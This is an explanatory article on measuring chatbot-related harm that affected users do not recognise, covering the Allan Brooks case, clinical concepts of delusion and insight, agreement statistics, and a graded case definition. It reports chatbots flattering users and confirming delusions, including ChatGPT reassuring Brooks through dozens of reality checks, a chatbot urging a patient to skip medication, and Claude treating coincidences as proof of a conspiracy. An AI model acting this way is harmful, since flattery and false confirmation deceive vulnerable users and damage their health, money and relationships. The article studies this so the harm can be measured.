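# Measuring harm from conversational AI when affected users do not recognise it

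## Why users may not see the harm a chatbot does

Some people talk to chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for hours a day. Since 2025, clinicians, journalists and support groups have described users who ended up cut off from their families, out of work, or certain of something false that the chatbot had confirmed after long conversations. "AI psychosis" is the popular name for delusions that appear or deepen alongside heavy chatbot use. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* points out that it is not a clinical diagnosis.

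Unrecognised harm is harm that the affected person denies, does not notice or does not attribute to its cause at the time they are asked. Developers and researchers who want to know how common such harm is, or whether a new model has made it rarer, can start by asking users, but some of the people worst affected will sincerely answer that all is well. Measuring it therefore takes evidence that does not depend on the user's judgement.

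### Allan Brooks, May 2025

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and recipes for about two years when he asked it about the number pi on 6 May 2025. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reconstructs what followed. ChatGPT's replies praised his musings about numbers that change over time, then presented them as a new kind of mathematics. On 8 May Brooks bought a paid plan to keep going. A week later he was writing to the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police to warn them that the theory had broken modern encryption. He spent more than ten hours a day in the conversation, barely ate, and peered through the curtains before going out in case a black van had come for him. He had asked Gemini a leading question about the claims, and its reply mentioned a modern-day Einstein. On 24 May he described them to Gemini again, this time as a more neutral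 hypothetical, and it put the odds of their being true near zero. He spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's messages into the other, and by the end he no longer believed the claims.

Brooks later sued OpenAI. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that he spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and that it reassured him each time.

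No one sent Brooks a satisfaction survey on 14 May, but his conduct that week makes it fairly safe to guess his answers. He had just paid for ChatGPT, so he would have called it useful and said he meant to keep using it. He thought he had co-authored a world-changing discovery, so he would most likely have answered no to a question about harm. OpenAI's usage figures would also have suggested a happy customer, with a new subscription and ten-hour days. Ten days later he would have given the opposite answers. He told ChatGPT then that it had made his mental health "2,000 times worse", as he recalls in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He also complained to OpenAI's support staff, but only after he had stopped believing in the discovery. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*,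 reports that the replies he got were largely generic or misdirected, with advice on personalisation settings.

A question about fear or sleep might have revealed distress that a question about satisfaction would miss. Within days of writing to the agencies, Brooks told the chatbot that he needed human help and had lost his mind. The logs also provided evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) over one conversation with more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. According to the Tech Justice Law Project filing, they flagged 83% of those messages for over-validating Brooks. This figure describes the chatbot's replies and does not directly measure Brooks's state of mind, but obtaining it did not require his agreement.

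### The clinical vocabulary

A delusion is a fixed false belief that a person holds despite strong contrary evidence and that their culture or religion does not explain. Brooks's belief fits this definition imperfectly, because he kept asking whether he was wrong and gave the idea up soon after he got a plain answer. Delusion reinforcement occurs when a chatbot's replies confirm, elaborate or reward a user's delusion. When Brooks told ChatGPT on 19 May that his brother suspected mania, it replied with a long message that included a section on why Brooks was not experiencing delusions of grandeur.

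Insight is a person's awareness that they are ill, that an experience is a symptom and that they need help. It comes in degrees and can change from day to day, as Brooks's plea for human help suggests. Anosognosia is a narrower condition in which brain disease makes a person unaware of their own deficit. For example, someone whose arm is paralysed by a stroke may maintain that it moves. Clinicians distinguish this from motivated denial, in which a person half knows the truth but avoids it. A gentler or more private question may help someone in denial acknowledge a problem, but it will do little for someone with anosognosia.

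Self-report covers whatever users state about their own condition in a survey, rating, complaint or interview. An informant is someone who knows the user and reports on them, such as a partner, parent or friend. An informant who answers in the user's place gives a proxy report, which can depend heavily on whether the instruction asks for the informant's own view or the answer the user would give. If a researcher had asked Allan Brooks's older brother in mid-May how Allan was doing, the brother would probably have described a man in trouble. If asked how Allan himself would answer, he might accurately have said that Allan believed he was on the verge of something great.

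### Four reasons for reporting no harm

A harmed user may report no harm because they cannot see it, see a change but not its cause, know about the harm but will not disclose it, or experience an effect too small or slow to notice. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person. Distinguishing them is useful because each makes a different set of measures unreliable.

Self-reports, even anonymous ones, are unreliable when users don't recognise the harm. James, a New York State user whose story Michigan Public tells alongside that of Brooks, spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He still believed he was rescuing a sentient being when he came across a newspaper article about Brooks and, a few paragraphs in, recognised himself. Even a well-worded survey the day before would probably have missed the harm.

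*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 185 accounts of harm that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through an online form. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners and other people close to a user wrote 90. Loss of insight appeared in 40.5% of the accounts and was 37.9 percentage points more common in the second-hand ones, which works out at roughly 60% against 22%. This gap is consistent with users missing harm that others notice, but some of it may arise because the second-hand reports describe more severe or conspicuous cases, as Morrin and colleagues acknowledge. On the other hand, everyone who wrote a first-hand account was aware enough to fill in a form about harm, and a survey during an episode would reach people with less awareness. Researchers can avoid relying on users' awareness during an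 episode by using informants, conversation logs or, for users who recover, later interviews.

Sometimes people can see a change in a user without knowing its cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a first episode of psychosis who had improved little after six weeks on the antipsychotic paliperidone. His parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. The drug appeared to be failing. Then a peer-support worker who had gained his trust confirmed that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, whose replies agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. Poor insight may also have contributed to the treatment failure. Over about three months of long-acting injections and work on his chatbot use, his delusions loosened and he began to say he was disappointed that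 the chatbot had misled him.

Users who blame a harm on something other than the chatbot do not complain to the company that runs it. They also cannot accurately answer survey questions about what the chatbot has done to them, and their medical records will not show the link unless a clinician thinks to ask about chatbots. They can still answer plain questions about symptoms, sleep or work. Experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of chatbot use also still work, because researchers can identify the cause by comparing the groups, even if participants do not recognise it.

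Other users keep quiet out of shame or fear. Brooks sidestepped his colleagues' questions and told ChatGPT that he was "downplaying it" to his brother. Speaking openly can also have bad consequences. Milton describes how Joe Alary, another Ontario man, ended up in a psychiatric ward after his therapist called the police during a session because he sounded manic. In *The Parallel Consultation*, Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) report that 19.2% of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 surveyed in November 2025 had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those users, 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful and 63.3% had told no one about it.

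Hiding chatbot use is different from hiding harm, so the survey only hints at how much harm people hide. Still, these respondents told researchers what they had told nobody else, which suggests that a confidential questionnaire can reveal things people would not disclose in a named complaint or to a doctor. Friends and relatives are poor sources of information in these cases. James's friends knew he was excited about an AI project but did not know how deeply involved he was. The University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis* warns that users who tell nobody about the chatbot or their paranoid ideas could get into deeper trouble. Their relatives would also have little to report.

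Some effects are too small for anyone to feel. Imagine that a chatbot raises loneliness by 2 points on a 100-point scale over six months, while people's scores vary with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10 points. No user, partner or doctor could distinguish those 2 points from ordinary ups and downs. But if researchers compare 1,000 randomly chosen users with 1,000 non-users, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about 0.45 points, which is small enough to detect the effect clearly. The experiment cannot identify which users became lonelier because of the chatbot. Rating single replies also misses slow effects, as does reading logs one conversation at a time. Among the 64 accounts in Morrin and colleagues that gave a length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months.

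### Checking a measure against the truth

To learn how much a low-cost measure misses, researchers compare it with a reference standard, the best available judgement of who is affected. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, clinicians interview each user, read the logs, speak to a relative, and conclude that the chatbot has harmed 40. Separately, every user answers a single question about whether the chatbot has harmed them.

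| | Clinicians find harm | Clinicians find no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User answers yes | 10 | 48 | 58 |
| User answers no | 30 | 912 | 942 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the measure flags, here 10 of 40, or 25%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, 912 of 960, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases, 10 of 58, or 17%. Most of the people the survey flags are therefore not true cases, but a company that looked only at the totals would see 5.8% of users reporting harm against a true rate of 4%, and might think the survey only slightly overstates harm.

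Positive predictive value also falls as the harm becomes rarer. If 40 of 10,000 users were harmed, the question, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 10 of them and 498 unharmed users, and the value would fall to 2%.

An average sensitivity can hide how rarely a measure detects harm in the users least able to recognise it. Suppose a survey asks 40 harmed users whether a chatbot has harmed them. Of the 20 with mild problems and good insight, 9 answer yes, but of the 20 with firm delusions, only one does. Sensitivity is 25% overall, but 45% for the mild cases and 5% for the delusional ones. The reference standard can also mislead if researchers recruit all their true cases from people who came forward, because they then cannot find out how the measure performs on people who did not.

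Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It equals observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement, so perfect agreement gives 1 and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the table, users and clinicians agree on 922 of 1,000 people, but both answer "no harm" so often that chance alone would produce about 90.7% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.922 − 0.907) / (1 − 0.907), or about 0.16.

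The paired raters in Morrin and colleagues agreed about harm to others, a rare event, in 93.5% of accounts, but kappa was only 0.27. They agreed about whether delusions were present in only 70.8% of accounts, yet kappa was higher, at 0.52. A kappa of 0.52 indicates moderate agreement. The raters had clinical experience, but they worked from brief accounts that did not always describe how firmly the user held the belief. A reference standard built from such accounts would contain considerable error.

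For scores on a scale, researchers use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the people studied rather than from differences between raters or random error. Suppose five users rate their own distress at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their partners rate them at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The ordinary correlation is 1, because the two sets of scores rise together. The version of the intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement is only 0.36, because the partners always score 3 points higher. The version that measures only consistency is 1, so it matters which version a study reports.

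None of these figures can establish that the raters are right. In the first days, Brooks sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic about the new mathematics. His ratings and theirs would have agreed almost perfectly, even though all five people would have been wrong.

### Where the evidence can come from

Several studies already use evidence other than what users thought at the time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses real conversations. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger 'delusional spirals'* counts 19 of them and links them to ruined relationships and careers. The participants had reported the harm themselves, so the findings may not hold for users who still see no harm. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tests the models directly in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, comparing public chat apps with the programming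 interfaces used in most testing. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a hospital case of a man in his 30s, with excerpts from the chats that appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

| Source of evidence | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report during use | Feelings, beliefs and whatever the user is willing to disclose | Harm the user cannot see, blames on something else or hides |
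| Informants | Changes in sleep, mood, work and relationships | Private conversations and beliefs the user conceals |
| Conversation logs | The words on both sides, and often their timing | Most of the user's life away from the chatbot |
| Model tests | How a given model replies to signs of delusion | Any effect on a real person |
| Experiments | The average effect of one kind of chatbot use against another | Very rare harms, and which individuals the chatbot harmed |
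| Medical records | Diagnoses, admissions and treatment | People who never seek care, and chatbot use that no clinician asked about |
| Later interviews | The user's own account once insight has returned | Users who have died, do not respond or have not regained insight |

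## Deciding what counts as harm when the user disagrees

Two researchers can read the same chat log, agree on every fact in it, and still disagree about whether the chatbot harmed the user. One may count any reply that endorses a false belief as harm, while the other may require a consequence such as a lost job or an emptied bank account. Since the user may be unable to settle the disagreement, researchers need a definition of harm that doesn't depend on the user's agreement but still allows for the possibility that the user is right.

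### Four things to measure

A study can record what the chatbot said, changes in the user's beliefs, changes in their daily life, and how they later judge the episode. Often only some of these indicate harm. On 8 May, for instance, Allan Brooks had begun to believe ChatGPT's flattery but had lost little beyond the price of a subscription.

The chatbot's words are the easiest to study because a rater with the log can mark every reply against a written rubric without consulting the user. But the same reply can affect people very differently. If a chatbot tells a novelist and a frightened, sleepless man that the government is watching them, the novelist may use the line in a book and the man may flee his home.

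To measure a change in belief, a researcher needs at least two dated readings from interviews or the user's own messages. Each reading has to show how strongly the user holds the belief, because a chatbot may strengthen a suspicion the user already had. Some people are harmed without believing anything false, though. For example, someone can lose a job because of months of late-night role-play that they know is fiction.

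Other people and ordinary records can often confirm changes in sleep, money, work, relationships and safety. Bank statements show spending, and message timestamps show that someone was awake at 4 a.m. But these changes may have another cause, such as a new baby that keeps someone awake or a redundancy that drains their savings. A delusion can also grow for weeks without disrupting daily life.

The user's judgement on reflection is the only one of these measures that lets the user make the final decision about whether they were harmed. It comes too late to help during the episode, and some users never give it. Shame, a lawsuit or a newspaper interview may also shape how people later describe the episode.

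### Potential and actualised disempowerment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define situational disempowerment, a kind of harm broader than delusion. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with their values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves the user in any of these directions.

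One example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince this person that the site is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there, which would make their beliefs inaccurate. Or the person might know the facts but come under pressure, without noticing, to rank economic needs above a forest they care about, which would be an inauthentic value judgement. Or they might know the facts and value the forest, but run short of time and let the chatbot write a public comment that misstates their position. Their action would then be misaligned with their values.

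Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, and they don't list which values are good. An outsider applying their definition of disempowerment therefore checks the user's beliefs against the facts, but the user's judgements and actions only against what the user cares about. They also don't count every loss or dependence as harm. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device has lost a skill but is no less able to live by their values. They treat emotional attachment to a chatbot, and deference to it as an authority, as "amplifying factors" that may make disempowerment more likely but are not themselves disempowerment.

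A transcript seldom reveals a user's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and also shapes how the patient understands the illness. That potential exists even if the doctor behaves impeccably. For beliefs, they grade this potential by what the chatbot does. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, validating a questionable belief is moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information is severe.

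The harm becomes actual when the user adopts the distorted belief, makes the inauthentic judgement or takes the misaligned action. Sometimes the conversation contains evidence of this, such as the user expressing regret ("I can't believe I listened to what you said") or describing something they did because of a false belief.

Action on a false belief is more useful than regret as evidence of unrecognised harm, because people can express regret only once they have some insight. Brooks's warnings to the National Security Agency, for example, would have counted on the day he sent them. Distorted values rarely produce such evidence, and Sharma and colleagues detected no actualised distortion of value judgements in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They caution that a conversation without such markers may still have done harm.

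The definition also leaves out some losses that a doctor or an employer would notice. For example, it does not count lost sleep as harm when a user knowingly gives up sleep to use a chatbot and would defend that choice, because the user has accurate beliefs and is acting on their own values. Researchers who care about sleep have to record it separately.

### How clinicians grade a delusion

Psychiatrists have long rated delusions by degree, which helps researchers judge whether a chatbot made one worse. Interviewers who follow the *Psychotic Symptom Ratings Scales User Manual* (2009) score six items from 0 to 4. Two cover preoccupation (how often the person thinks about the belief, and for how long), two cover distress (how often and how intense), one covers conviction, and one covers disruption to life. The table paraphrases four of the six items.

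| Score | Preoccupation | Conviction | Intensity of distress | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Less than once a week | None | None | None |
| 1 | At least weekly | Under 10% | Slight | Minimal, such as poorer concentration |
| 2 | At least daily | 10–49% | Moderate | Some loss of daytime, family or social activity, but not in hospital |
| 3 | At least hourly | 50–99% | Marked | Severe, usually needing hospital |
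| 4 | Almost continuous | 100% | Extreme | Complete, in hospital and unable to keep up any activity |

In mid-May, Brooks would probably have scored 4 for preoccupation, given his ten-hour days, and 3 for conviction, since he kept asking whether the theory was real. He would have scored around 2 for disruption.

All these scores depend largely on the person's own answers, which is a problem when insight is poor. A delighted user scores 0 for distress. To score disruption, the interviewer asks how the person's beliefs have interfered with work or relationships, so a user who blames a lost job on a jealous boss may score 0 there too. Self-report may work quite well for conviction, however, even in people who would deny any harm. Someone who is entirely certain of a delusion has no reason to play it down to a respectful interviewer, and under the manual, interviewers should not let their questions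 suggest disbelief.

Adding up the items can hide important differences between users. Suppose one user is certain, absorbed and thrilled, and scores 4 on conviction and both preoccupation items and 0 on the rest. Another is half-convinced and frightened, and scores 2 on everything. Both total 12, but a survey about distress would find only the second. In *The multidimensional measurement of the positive symptoms of psychosis*, Steel, Garety and colleagues studied 276 people who had recently relapsed and concluded that psychiatrists' most commonly used measures fail to reflect important dimensions of psychotic symptoms.

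Appelbaum and colleagues' *Dimensional Approach to Delusions* (1999) reports the largest differences between these dimensions. Interviewers screened 1,136 recently admitted psychiatric patients in three US cities and rated the 328 who had definite or possible delusions. Most of the dimensions were modestly correlated (0.15 to 0.53), but conviction had no significant correlation with whether people acted on the delusion or held back from doing things because of it. Patients with grandiose delusions, the type most like Brooks's belief in his world-changing discovery, scored high on conviction and low on action. Persecutory delusions came with more distress and more action. These patients were ill enough to be in hospital, so the pattern may differ among chatbot users, but it is a reason not to treat a user's certainty as a sign of danger or their calm as a sign of safety.

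A high threshold for conviction would also miss people. *Factors of Attenuated Positive Symptoms* notes that even in psychosis, patients often hold delusions without full or even high conviction. A system that grades severity mainly by conviction may therefore overlook some people who need care.

Raters do not have to be psychiatrists. In the hospital study, 19 interviewers, most without clinical backgrounds, scored the same 15 videotaped interviews. Their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was above 0.83 for every dimension that Appelbaum and colleagues kept except pervasiveness (how far the delusion spreads through a person's life), where it was 0.46. Classifying delusions by topic was less reliable. Appelbaum rechecked every form and changed the recorded types in 172 of the 328 cases, usually by adding one.

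### Why falsity is a poor test

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, describes delusion in two ways. Its glossary requires the belief to be false, but its chapter on psychotic disorders drops that requirement and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009) points out, in favour of the second description, that a delusion can happen to be true. For example, a man may have a delusion that his wife is unfaithful, held on absurd grounds and against all argument, while she is in fact having an affair.

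The opposite mistake is to call a true claim a delusion. In the early 1970s Martha Mitchell, whose husband was the US Attorney General, said that White House officials were breaking the law and that guards had held her in a California hotel to keep her from talking. Many people attributed her claims to mental illness. The Watergate scandal proved her right about the crimes, and in 1975 James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, confirmed that she had been held captive. The psychologist Brendan Maher used the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for cases where a clinician diagnoses a delusion because the patient's story sounds improbable and nobody has checked it.

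Anyone who works from transcripts alone is prone to mistaking a true account for a false one. For example, a nurse might tell a chatbot that her managers are falsifying records and monitoring her email, and the chatbot might agree. Neither a human rater nor an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score conversations against a written rubric) can check her story with the hospital. A rater or judge that treats the story as false will record severe reality distortion, even if the story is true.

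It's safer to score the grounds for the belief. Sharma and colleagues report that in some conversations Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences of timing as proof of a conspiracy. That reasoning is bad even if someone really is following the user. A chatbot that tells the nurse to keep copies of the altered records and show them to a lawyer has encouraged her to test her claim. The grounds are also easier to judge than the belief itself when no evidence could settle whether it is true. Some delusions are unfalsifiable in practice, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, and James's belief that ChatGPT was a trapped, sentient being may be one of them.

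Religious belief raises a different difficulty. The Society of Apothecaries' *Simons Story* (2022), a teaching exercise, describes Simon, a man facing an accusation that he said was false and expensive to fight. He prayed at a small altar at home and found that candle wax had marked certain words and letters on several pages of his father's Bible. The marked text had no explicit meaning, but Simon took it as a direct message from God that he had a special mission.

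The usual exemption for beliefs explained by a person's culture does not settle his case, because his congregation might accept that God answers prayer and still balk at the wax. Critics cited by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science object that it is unclear why sharing a belief should stop it being a delusion, and that the exemption makes group delusions impossible by definition. These objections have practical importance for chatbots, because people who believe their chatbots are conscious can find each other online and become a subculture within weeks. A practical rule would be to exempt a belief only if the user's community held it before the conversations began.

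Unusual beliefs are also too common to count as harm in themselves. *Measurement of delusional ideation in the normal population* reports that, on average, one in four ordinary adults said yes to each item on the Peters Delusions Inventory, a questionnaire about delusion-like ideas. *The neurobiology of schizotypy* quotes Peters's summary: "It is not what you believe but how you believe it". Distress distinguishes patients from healthy people better than the number of odd beliefs does. In *Social Connectedness Across the Psychosis Spectrum*, members of new religious movements had about as many delusional ideas as people with psychosis but were less distressed by them, perhaps partly because they had more people to turn to in a crisis.

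That finding is a reason for tolerance, but there is also a problem with using distress to detect chatbot harm. Being around others who accept a person's beliefs may make those beliefs easier to live with, and a chatbot can offer that acceptance at any hour. Its replies could plausibly lower a user's distress while strengthening their conviction, and a researcher who tracked only distress would record an improvement.

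Raters also cannot assume that religious delusions are especially rigid. In Appelbaum and colleagues' study, religious and grandiose delusions both scored high on conviction. But *Psychological characteristics of religious delusions* found that, among 383 people with schizophrenia-spectrum diagnoses, those with religious delusions showed no more conviction than the others and were more willing to consider alternatives. These participants came from studies of talking therapy, so they may have been more open to discussion than most patients. Even so, asking people how sure they are is a better way to judge conviction than relying on whether the delusion is religious.

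### May outsiders call a contented user harmed?

Some people will object, partly out of worry about paternalism, that outsiders have no standing to tell a contented adult that a chatbot has harmed them. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism as limiting someone's liberty or interfering with their decisions, against their will or values, for their own good. Scoring a log that a user has agreed to share does neither. But scores have consequences. A company may withdraw a companion that someone loves, or a user may end up in a psychiatric ward, as Joe Alary did.

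Philosophers who dislike paternalism still tend to accept some forms of it. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments against it in John Stuart Mill. The first, a utilitarian argument that interference usually does more harm than good, creates only a presumption against paternalism. Even the second, which appeals to the absolute value of free choice, permits some forms. Richard Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes a "soft" version that allows interference only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. A decision to stop medication because a chatbot agreed that all chemicals are poisons might meet that condition.

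This doesn't fully answer the objection, which is also about knowledge. A user presumably knows more about how their own life is going than a stranger with a rubric. There are three main replies, and an invented case shows how much each one establishes. Helen is 52 and divorced, and spends two hours every evening with an AI partner. She knows it is a program. She sleeps well, does her job, can afford the subscription, and says she is happier than she was in her marriage. She used to see her friends every week and now sees them once a month. Her sister thinks the app is ruining her life.

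One reply is that some losses are real whatever the user says about them. This is convincing for a man who has stopped eating, but Helen's only possible loss is time with her friends, and whether that is a loss depends on how much she wanted it. A researcher who just counts evenings out has adopted the sister's standard. The *Psychotic Symptom Ratings Scales User Manual* sets a more careful standard. Its disruption item considers social and family relationships only "if present", so a solitary life is not in itself a symptom. If Helen started missing work or borrowing money for the app, the reply would apply to her too.

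Another reply appeals to the user's own earlier values. Suppose Helen wrote to a friend two years ago that she hoped to marry again, and now says she has no interest in it. Anyone who cites the letter is at least using Helen's own standard, but people often change their minds about marriage, and her earlier view doesn't automatically override her present one. Her chat log could show how the change came about. Her new view looks less like her own if the chatbot disparaged every man she planned to meet, and more like a considered decision if she went on six dates, disliked them and told the chatbot so. Researchers will seldom have such a letter, but they could ask new users what they want from the next few years, before the chatbot has had time to influence the answer.

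The remaining reply is that the user may come to agree later, as Brooks did. If Helen leaves the app in three years and says that it deprived her of a second marriage, that is evidence of harm, though a new partner's embarrassment about the app could also explain her regret. If she is still happy, a critic can say that she is still under its influence, but then nothing she says could count in the chatbot's favour. Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand which answer would count against harm. They might accept her endorsement if she still gives it after a month away from the app and a frank conversation with her sister.

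On these facts, Helen has not been harmed, and a study that counted her would be measuring the researchers' distaste. The objection therefore holds for her, but not for Brooks. It also gives a reason for caution in real cases, because abruptly correcting a harmful delusion may not help the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who has believed for years that they are a famous television broadcaster. Learning that they have instead been mentally unwell could bring on depression and suicidal thoughts.

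### A case definition at three levels of certainty

Epidemiologists often sort cases of a disease by how certain they are of each one. The sample definition below does the same for harm caused by reinforcing delusions. It does not cover harm to a user's values, which would require evidence of what those values were.

| Level | What researchers must find | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
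| Possible | Chatbot replies confirmed, elaborated or rewarded a belief with poor grounds, and the user later repeated it or built on it | The user may be joking, writing fiction or no more convinced than before |
| Probable | All of the above, plus dated evidence that conviction or preoccupation rose after the replies, a loss in sleep, money, work, relationships or safety that a source other than the user confirms, and a check on any claim that might be true | Something else, such as drugs or a manic episode, may have caused both the belief and the loss |
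| Confirmed | All of the above, plus two clinicians who interview the user, consider other causes and separately conclude that the conversations contributed | Both clinicians may share the same mistaken assumption |

Neither a user's denial nor an admission changes the level at any stage, although a user who has recovered may supply a missing date or explain where the money went. Even while James would have denied any harm, researchers with his chat logs and the receipts for his $900 computer setup could have classed him as a probable case if the logs showed his conviction growing. If Helen came to believe on poor grounds that her AI partner was a real man typing from another city, and its replies encouraged her, she would be a possible case. She would remain one unless the belief led to some loss.

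Studies should report the number at each level, because merging them changes the result. Among the hospital patients in the study by Appelbaum and colleagues, 285 were definitely delusional and 43 possibly so, and including the doubtful cases raised the total by 15%. In chat logs, where raters can check far less, the doubtful share will probably be much larger. Before seeing any data, researchers also need to decide how large a loss must be to count as harm. A threshold set as a share of income would be fairer than one in dollars, because a loss of $900, which is a month's rent for some users, would barely affect others.

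## What psychiatry knows about self-reports when insight is poor

A user's denial cannot settle whether a chatbot has harmed them, but their other answers may still be useful. Psychiatrists face the same problem with schizophrenia, a long-term illness that often brings delusions and hallucinations. They have compared patients' self-reports with test results and the views of doctors and relatives. Most patients report on themselves more accurately than the stereotype of someone who denies everything would suggest, except those who most resemble a user deep in a delusion.

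### How clinicians rate insight

Insight has several parts, and a person can have one without the others. *Relationship Between Cognitive and Clinical Insight* explains that the psychiatrist Anthony David counted compliance with treatment as one of them. But a man may take his tablets every day to please his mother while insisting that the voices he hears are real.

Cooke, Peters and colleagues (2007), in *Insight, distress and coping styles in schizophrenia*, analysed 57 outpatients' answers on two insight measures and found that the items fell into four groups: attributing one's problems to an illness, accepting medication, noticing that something is wrong, and recognising strange experiences as strange. The sample is small for this kind of analysis, but the difference between noticing a problem and calling it an illness fits the case of Allan Brooks, who, days before he gave up his theory,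 told ChatGPT that he had lost his mind.

The quickest rating is item G12 of the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard interview-based measure of schizophrenia symptoms. The clinician gives a single score from 1 (no impairment) to 7 (extreme). The definition, quoted in *Insight into cannabis use disorder in people with psychotic disorders* (Chesney, Lloyd and colleagues, 2026), covers failure to recognise illness, denial of the need for treatment, poor anticipation of consequences and unrealistic plans. Because one score covers all of these, someone who accepts his diagnosis but makes unrealistic plans could score the same as someone who denies being ill. In the outpatients that Cooke and colleagues studied, G12 correlated more strongly with acceptance of illness and medication (about 0.5) than with noticing problems or recognising symptoms (about 0.3).

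The expanded Schedule for the Assessment of Insight lets interviewers assess these parts separately. They ask, for example, "Do you think you have been experiencing any emotional or psychological changes or difficulties?", then whether this means something is wrong, whether it amounts to a mental illness, how the person explains it and what trouble it has caused. Totals run from 0 to 28, with higher scores for better insight, and *Internalized Stigma, Insight, Social Anxiety and Quality of Life in First-Episode Psychosis* notes that there is no cut-off. According to *Coping styles predict responsiveness to cognitive behaviour therapy in psychosis*, the schedule also covers openness to having one's beliefs contradicted. That item would be worth using with chatbot users, because they can score well on it without agreeing that they are ill.

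The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale is a questionnaire about how people treat their own beliefs. Respondents rate their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 3. Nine statements measure self-reflectiveness, which includes willingness to consider other explanations, and six measure self-certainty, meaning overconfidence and resistance to correction. Subtracting self-certainty from self-reflectiveness gives the overall score.

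*Cognitive insight and quality of life among psychiatric outpatients* describes the scale as distinguishing patients with psychosis from healthy people. Engh, Friis and colleagues (2007) could not reproduce this in *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder*. Self-certainty averaged 8.2 in 143 people with schizophrenia and related disorders and 8.0 in 64 healthy people. A single high score would therefore be weak evidence that a chatbot had harmed someone. A rise in the same person's score over several weeks would be stronger evidence, though people with rigid beliefs may not describe themselves as rigid.

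Testing ordinary chatbot users this way is feasible. In *Assessing cognitive insight in nonpsychiatric individuals and outpatients with schizophrenia in Taiwan* (2011), Kao, Wang and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 507 people without psychiatric illness. But the healthy participants in Oslo often skipped four items that seemed to refer to psychotic experiences, and Engh and colleagues advise leaving those items out of comparisons with patients.

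A bigger problem with using the measures that ask about illness outside the clinic is that their scoring assumes the person is ill. On the Birchwood Insight Scale, another questionnaire that Cooke and colleagues used, anyone who agrees with "I am mentally well" scores 0 instead of 2. This is reasonable for a patient with a confirmed diagnosis, but Helen, the contented user of an AI partner, would lose two points for agreeing truthfully. Before researchers call a chatbot user's insight poor, they need other evidence that the user has a problem to recognise.

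### Where patients and doctors part ways

The most detailed figures on how insight changes self-reports come from a large American trial of antipsychotic drugs that ran from 2001 to 2004. *Impaired insight in schizophrenia* (Lysaker, Weiden and colleagues, 2022) grouped the 1,431 patients with complete data at the start of the trial by G12 score. Physicians and patients had each rated the severity of the illness, with higher numbers meaning more severe. Patients had also rated their mental or emotional health from 1 (worst) to 100 (best).

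| Lack of insight (G12) | Patients | Severity, physician's rating | Severity, patient's rating | Patient's rating of own mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, absent | 309 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 58.5 |
| 2, minimal | 258 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 58.0 |
| 3, mild | 387 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 59.1 |
| 4, moderate | 339 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 59.0 |
| 5, moderate-severe | 80 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| 6 or 7, severe or extreme | 58 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 74.1 |

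As insight worsens, physicians rate patients as steadily more ill. Patients' ratings of themselves hardly change until their G12 score for lack of insight reaches 5, when they start to rate themselves as much less ill. The patients whom physicians rated most ill rated themselves least ill. They also had the lowest depression scores, so a survey about low mood would also have missed them.

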